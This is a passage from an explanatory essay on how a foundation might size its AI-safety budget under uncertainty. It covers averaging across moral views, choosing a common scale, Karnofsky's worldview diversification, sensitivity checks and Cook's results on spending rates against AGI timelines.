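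The foundation could also ignore probabilities below some threshold. A credence of 1% would exceed any sensible threshold, but the chance that one donation changes the outcome might fall below it. At the price assumed earlier, a billion dollars lowers existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, so a gift of a million has a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. A donor who ignores probabilities below one in a million would count that gift as worthless, even though a thousand such gifts together have a one-in-10,000 chance. According to a forum *Summary* of work by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, ignoring small probabilities keeps people from handing their wallet to a stranger who promises astronomical rewards, but Kosonen argues that it doesn't defeat the case for the far future.

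### Whether the scores share a scale

Averaging also assumes that one point of utility means the same thing under both objectives. The calculation above used leftover money as the common measure, so doubling the leftovers adds 0.69 points whether A is zero or a million. Survival is then worth different amounts under the two objectives.

The foundation could instead use survival as the common measure, scaling each objective so that a good outcome with the whole fund left scores 1. Survival then has the same value under each objective, while the value of money differs. With the same credences, the best budget falls from 98.8 million to 14.8 million, because the 1% credence now adds only about 0.05 to A.

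MacAskill and colleagues describe the same difficulty with two theories about population. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of happiness, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the average. The total view determines the answer to almost every real question about population if we assume the two theories agree about what is at stake in a world with one person, but the average view does if we assume they agree in a world with 10^100 people.

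They think some comparisons are still clear. If two theories differ only in that one counts just the people who already exist and the other counts everyone, then helping a living person has the same value on both. Much of the dispute about A has this form. A person-affecting donor and a follower of Bostrom can agree about what a dollar does for people alive today and disagree only about whether unborn people count. Leftover money spent on living people is then a reasonable common measure, and the vast A on Bostrom's view determines the decision.

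When theories have no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues recommend adjusting them so that their scores vary equally across the available options, which they argue gives each theory equal influence. If the options are all the budgets from zero to 100 million dollars, the foundation then spends about 15.9 million. So the choice of scale can change the budget by more than 80 million dollars, even with the credences fixed at 1% and 99%.

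### Dividing the budget

Karnofsky (2016), a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, gives the best-known defence of dividing resources in *Worldview Diversification*. He uses "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as helping the world's poor, improving the lives of farm animals or reducing global catastrophic risks. He proposed that Open Philanthropy put substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible.

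Part of his case is that money has diminishing returns. Suppose a foundation is choosing between ten worldviews, a grant does five times as much good under the best of them as under any other, and giving ten times as much to one worldview does only twice as much good. If a grant under any of the other nine does one unit of good, giving ten grants' worth of money to the best worldview does ten units, while giving one grant to each worldview does 14.

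This is really an argument for averaging, since it depends on comparing the worldviews on one scale, where spreading the money gives the highest total. Karnofsky notes that it fails if one worldview's opportunities are orders of magnitude better than the rest. That is the case when A is a million, so averaging puts nearly the whole fund into safety even though the foundation's safety spending has steeply diminishing returns.

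His other main argument doesn't need a common scale. In it, people with different values must agree on how to use a fortune before they know which of them will get it. They might agree that whoever gets it will fund everyone's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich person would lose up to half of what she could have achieved for her own cause, and the others would gain far more than they could have achieved alone.

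The foundation could strike a bargain of this kind between its two objectives. The table shows how three budgets score on each objective, as a percentage of the highest possible score.

| Spent on safety (millions) | If A is zero | If A is a million |
|---|---|---|
| 14.7 | 100% | 94% |
| 50 | 92% | 99% |
| 98.8 | 4% | 100% |

A budget of 50 million does well in both columns. Averaging gives up almost all the value of leftovers to gain the last 1% in the other column. These percentages, like the objective itself, depend on counting money in millions and scoring a catastrophe as zero. Someone who is sure that A is a million would not consider a 1% loss small, since 1% of a million is worth more than any amount of money the foundation could keep. But she would still prefer a budget of 50 million to the 15.5 million that the foundation spends when it divides its money by credence.

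Dividing the fund by credence can also give the view with less credence no influence. Suppose the manager who believes A is a million spends her one million dollars on safety. The other manager would spend about 14.5 million of her 99 million if she ignored that contribution. But she wants total safety spending to be only 14.7 million, so she can cut her own to 13.7 million. The total is then the same as if nobody had believed in the larger A. This happens whenever the share of the fund given to the larger A is 14.7% or less. To prevent it, the managers have to agree that neither will spend less because of what the other does.

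Kiely's two stocks of capital avoid this problem because he would divide the money by cause, and only one pot would pay for safety. But even if Dickens had added the other causes to his model, that would not have settled how large the safety pot should be. In the foundation's example, which has only one decision, a safety pot of 10 million dollars means 10 million dollars of safety spending, so choosing the size of the pot is the same as making the original decision about how much to spend.

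Karnofsky gave no formula for the sizes either. In practice, Open Philanthropy funded each cause until returns fell sharply or the money could clearly do more elsewhere. In 2016 he thought tens of millions of dollars a year could pay for the best opportunities in a field such as AI risk. Individual funders now plan to give that much, so the figure is a poor guide to the size of a safety pot today.

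*Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky 2018) lists considerations for setting the size of each pot, including the credence in each worldview, the total value at stake if it is right, and fairness agreements between worldviews. Counting the value at stake brings back the problem that dividing the fund was meant to avoid. If the foundation set each pot in proportion to credence times the value of a good outcome, 99.95% of the fund would go to the manager who believes A is a million. Only the fairness agreements could keep the pots closer in size.

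If the foundation is unsure about facts, it should average, because it has one set of values and so has nothing to negotiate. If it is unsure about values that it can't put on one scale, a negotiated budget is easier to defend than either extreme. A small donor needs neither rule, since her money barely affects the returns to any cause. Karnofsky thinks diversifying makes no sense for someone who gives $100 or even $100,000 a year.

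### Checks to run before acting

A foundation only needs to settle the inputs that would change what it does. Suppose it has chosen an A of 100 and logarithmic utility, which gives a best safety budget of $67.7 million. Suppose also that it can realistically run a programme of $33 million, $67 million or $99 million. It can change one input at a time and see whether a different programme scores best.

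| Input changed | Best x (millions) | Best programme (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 67 |
| A is 10 | 35.7 | 33 |
| A is 1,000 | 91.4 | 99 |
| Linear utility (γ = 0) | 95.8 | 99 |
| γ is 2 | 55.5 | 67 |
| Savings grow tenfold (G = 10) | 68.0 | 67 |
| Safety work is twice as effective | 75.5 | 67 |
| Safety work is a tenth as effective | 31.6 | 33 |

(As before, the utility functions agree on how much survival is worth before any boom. "Effective" refers to the most that spending can add to the chance of a good outcome, which is ten percentage points in the original example.)

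This foundation should spend its time estimating A and checking whether safety work is much less effective than it hopes. It doesn't need to know whether γ is 1 or 2. The example has no dates, but in the earlier two-decade version with an A of 100, raising the chance of AGI in the first decade from 20% to 50% raised first-decade spending from 48% to 62% of the fund.

Changing one input at a time can miss problems that arise when two inputs interact. In the table, a tenfold boom makes almost no difference, but only because utility is logarithmic. With linear utility, the same boom cuts the best budget from 95.8 million to 40.1 million and changes the programme from 99 million to 33 million. When γ is 2, the boom raises the best budget from 55.5 million to 78 million. The foundation should therefore test γ and G together.

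Varying a model's inputs will not reveal a mistake in its formula. Jones's 10 million simulations, for example, all used the same mixture of one-year and ten-year units. Converting all the money and time in a model to different units is a quick check for such errors.

### Schedules that hold up across many inputs

Cook, who built the Center on Long-Term Risk model with Corlouer, later looked for spending schedules that do well when nearly all the inputs are uncertain. He drew the inputs, including the return on investments, at random from wide ranges, so the fund could shrink as well as grow. He then compared simple schedules that split spending equally between research and influence.

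The best constant rate was 4 to 6% of the fund a year. When he allowed one rate until 2030 and another afterwards, the best pair was about 8% and then about 6%. Oddly, neither rate is below the range for a constant one, probably because he used few random samples. He cites the small number of samples as a reason to treat the results as preliminary. He also kept the original model's fire alarm, and he expected higher rates without it.

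These rates are well below the 25 to 35% that is optimal in the original model when AGI is about eight years away. A funder confident in its forecast can plan for one date, but a funder unsure of the date has to save some money in case AGI comes late. The lower rates are therefore a reasonable default for a funder with no strong view about timelines, but a poor choice for one with good evidence that AGI is close.

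Cook also estimated the value of better timeline forecasts. He took a short forecast with a median of 2027 and a medium one with a median of 2039, about five and 17 years away at the time. He found the best spending schedule for each and measured how much worse it does, in utility, if the other forecast is true. Utility here is the chance of success, discounted for other disasters.

| What the funder believed | What is true | Utility with the old schedule | Utility with the right schedule | Gain |
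|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium timelines | Short timelines | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Short timelines | Medium timelines | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |

Cook's summary appears to swap two figures. It gives the gains as 40% for moving from medium to short timelines and 20% for moving from short to medium, but in his detailed results the move from short to medium has the larger gain. This fits his discussion, where he says that better timelines are worth most to people who are very confident of short ones. In his second model, the gains are 18% for discovering that timelines are short and 45% for discovering that they are medium.

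A funder loses more by wrongly expecting AGI soon than by wrongly expecting a long wait. The first mistake leads it to spend money that would have grown for another decade, while after the second it has at least spent something by the time AGI arrives.

A new spending schedule brings large gains only to someone who was nearly certain about timelines and wrong. Cook finds little or no benefit when credence in short timelines changes by less than ten percentage points, and little when it moves from 40% to 60%.

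These results share the weaknesses of the original model. Cook accepted that the model handled spending after a warning incorrectly, but had not recomputed the results. He was also less confident in the estimates of what timelines are worth than in his earlier spending rates. Every test set the value of leftovers to zero, so the results don't show whether a different objective would change a donor's schedule.

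Cook thought that funders in 2022 were spending below even the medium-timeline schedule. If he was right, they should have spent more whichever forecast was true, and could have started before agreeing on dates. The same reasoning applies to A and γ. If a foundation spends 5 million dollars on safety and the best budget is at least 14.7 million under every objective it takes seriously, it can raise its budget to that level now and decide later whether to go higher.
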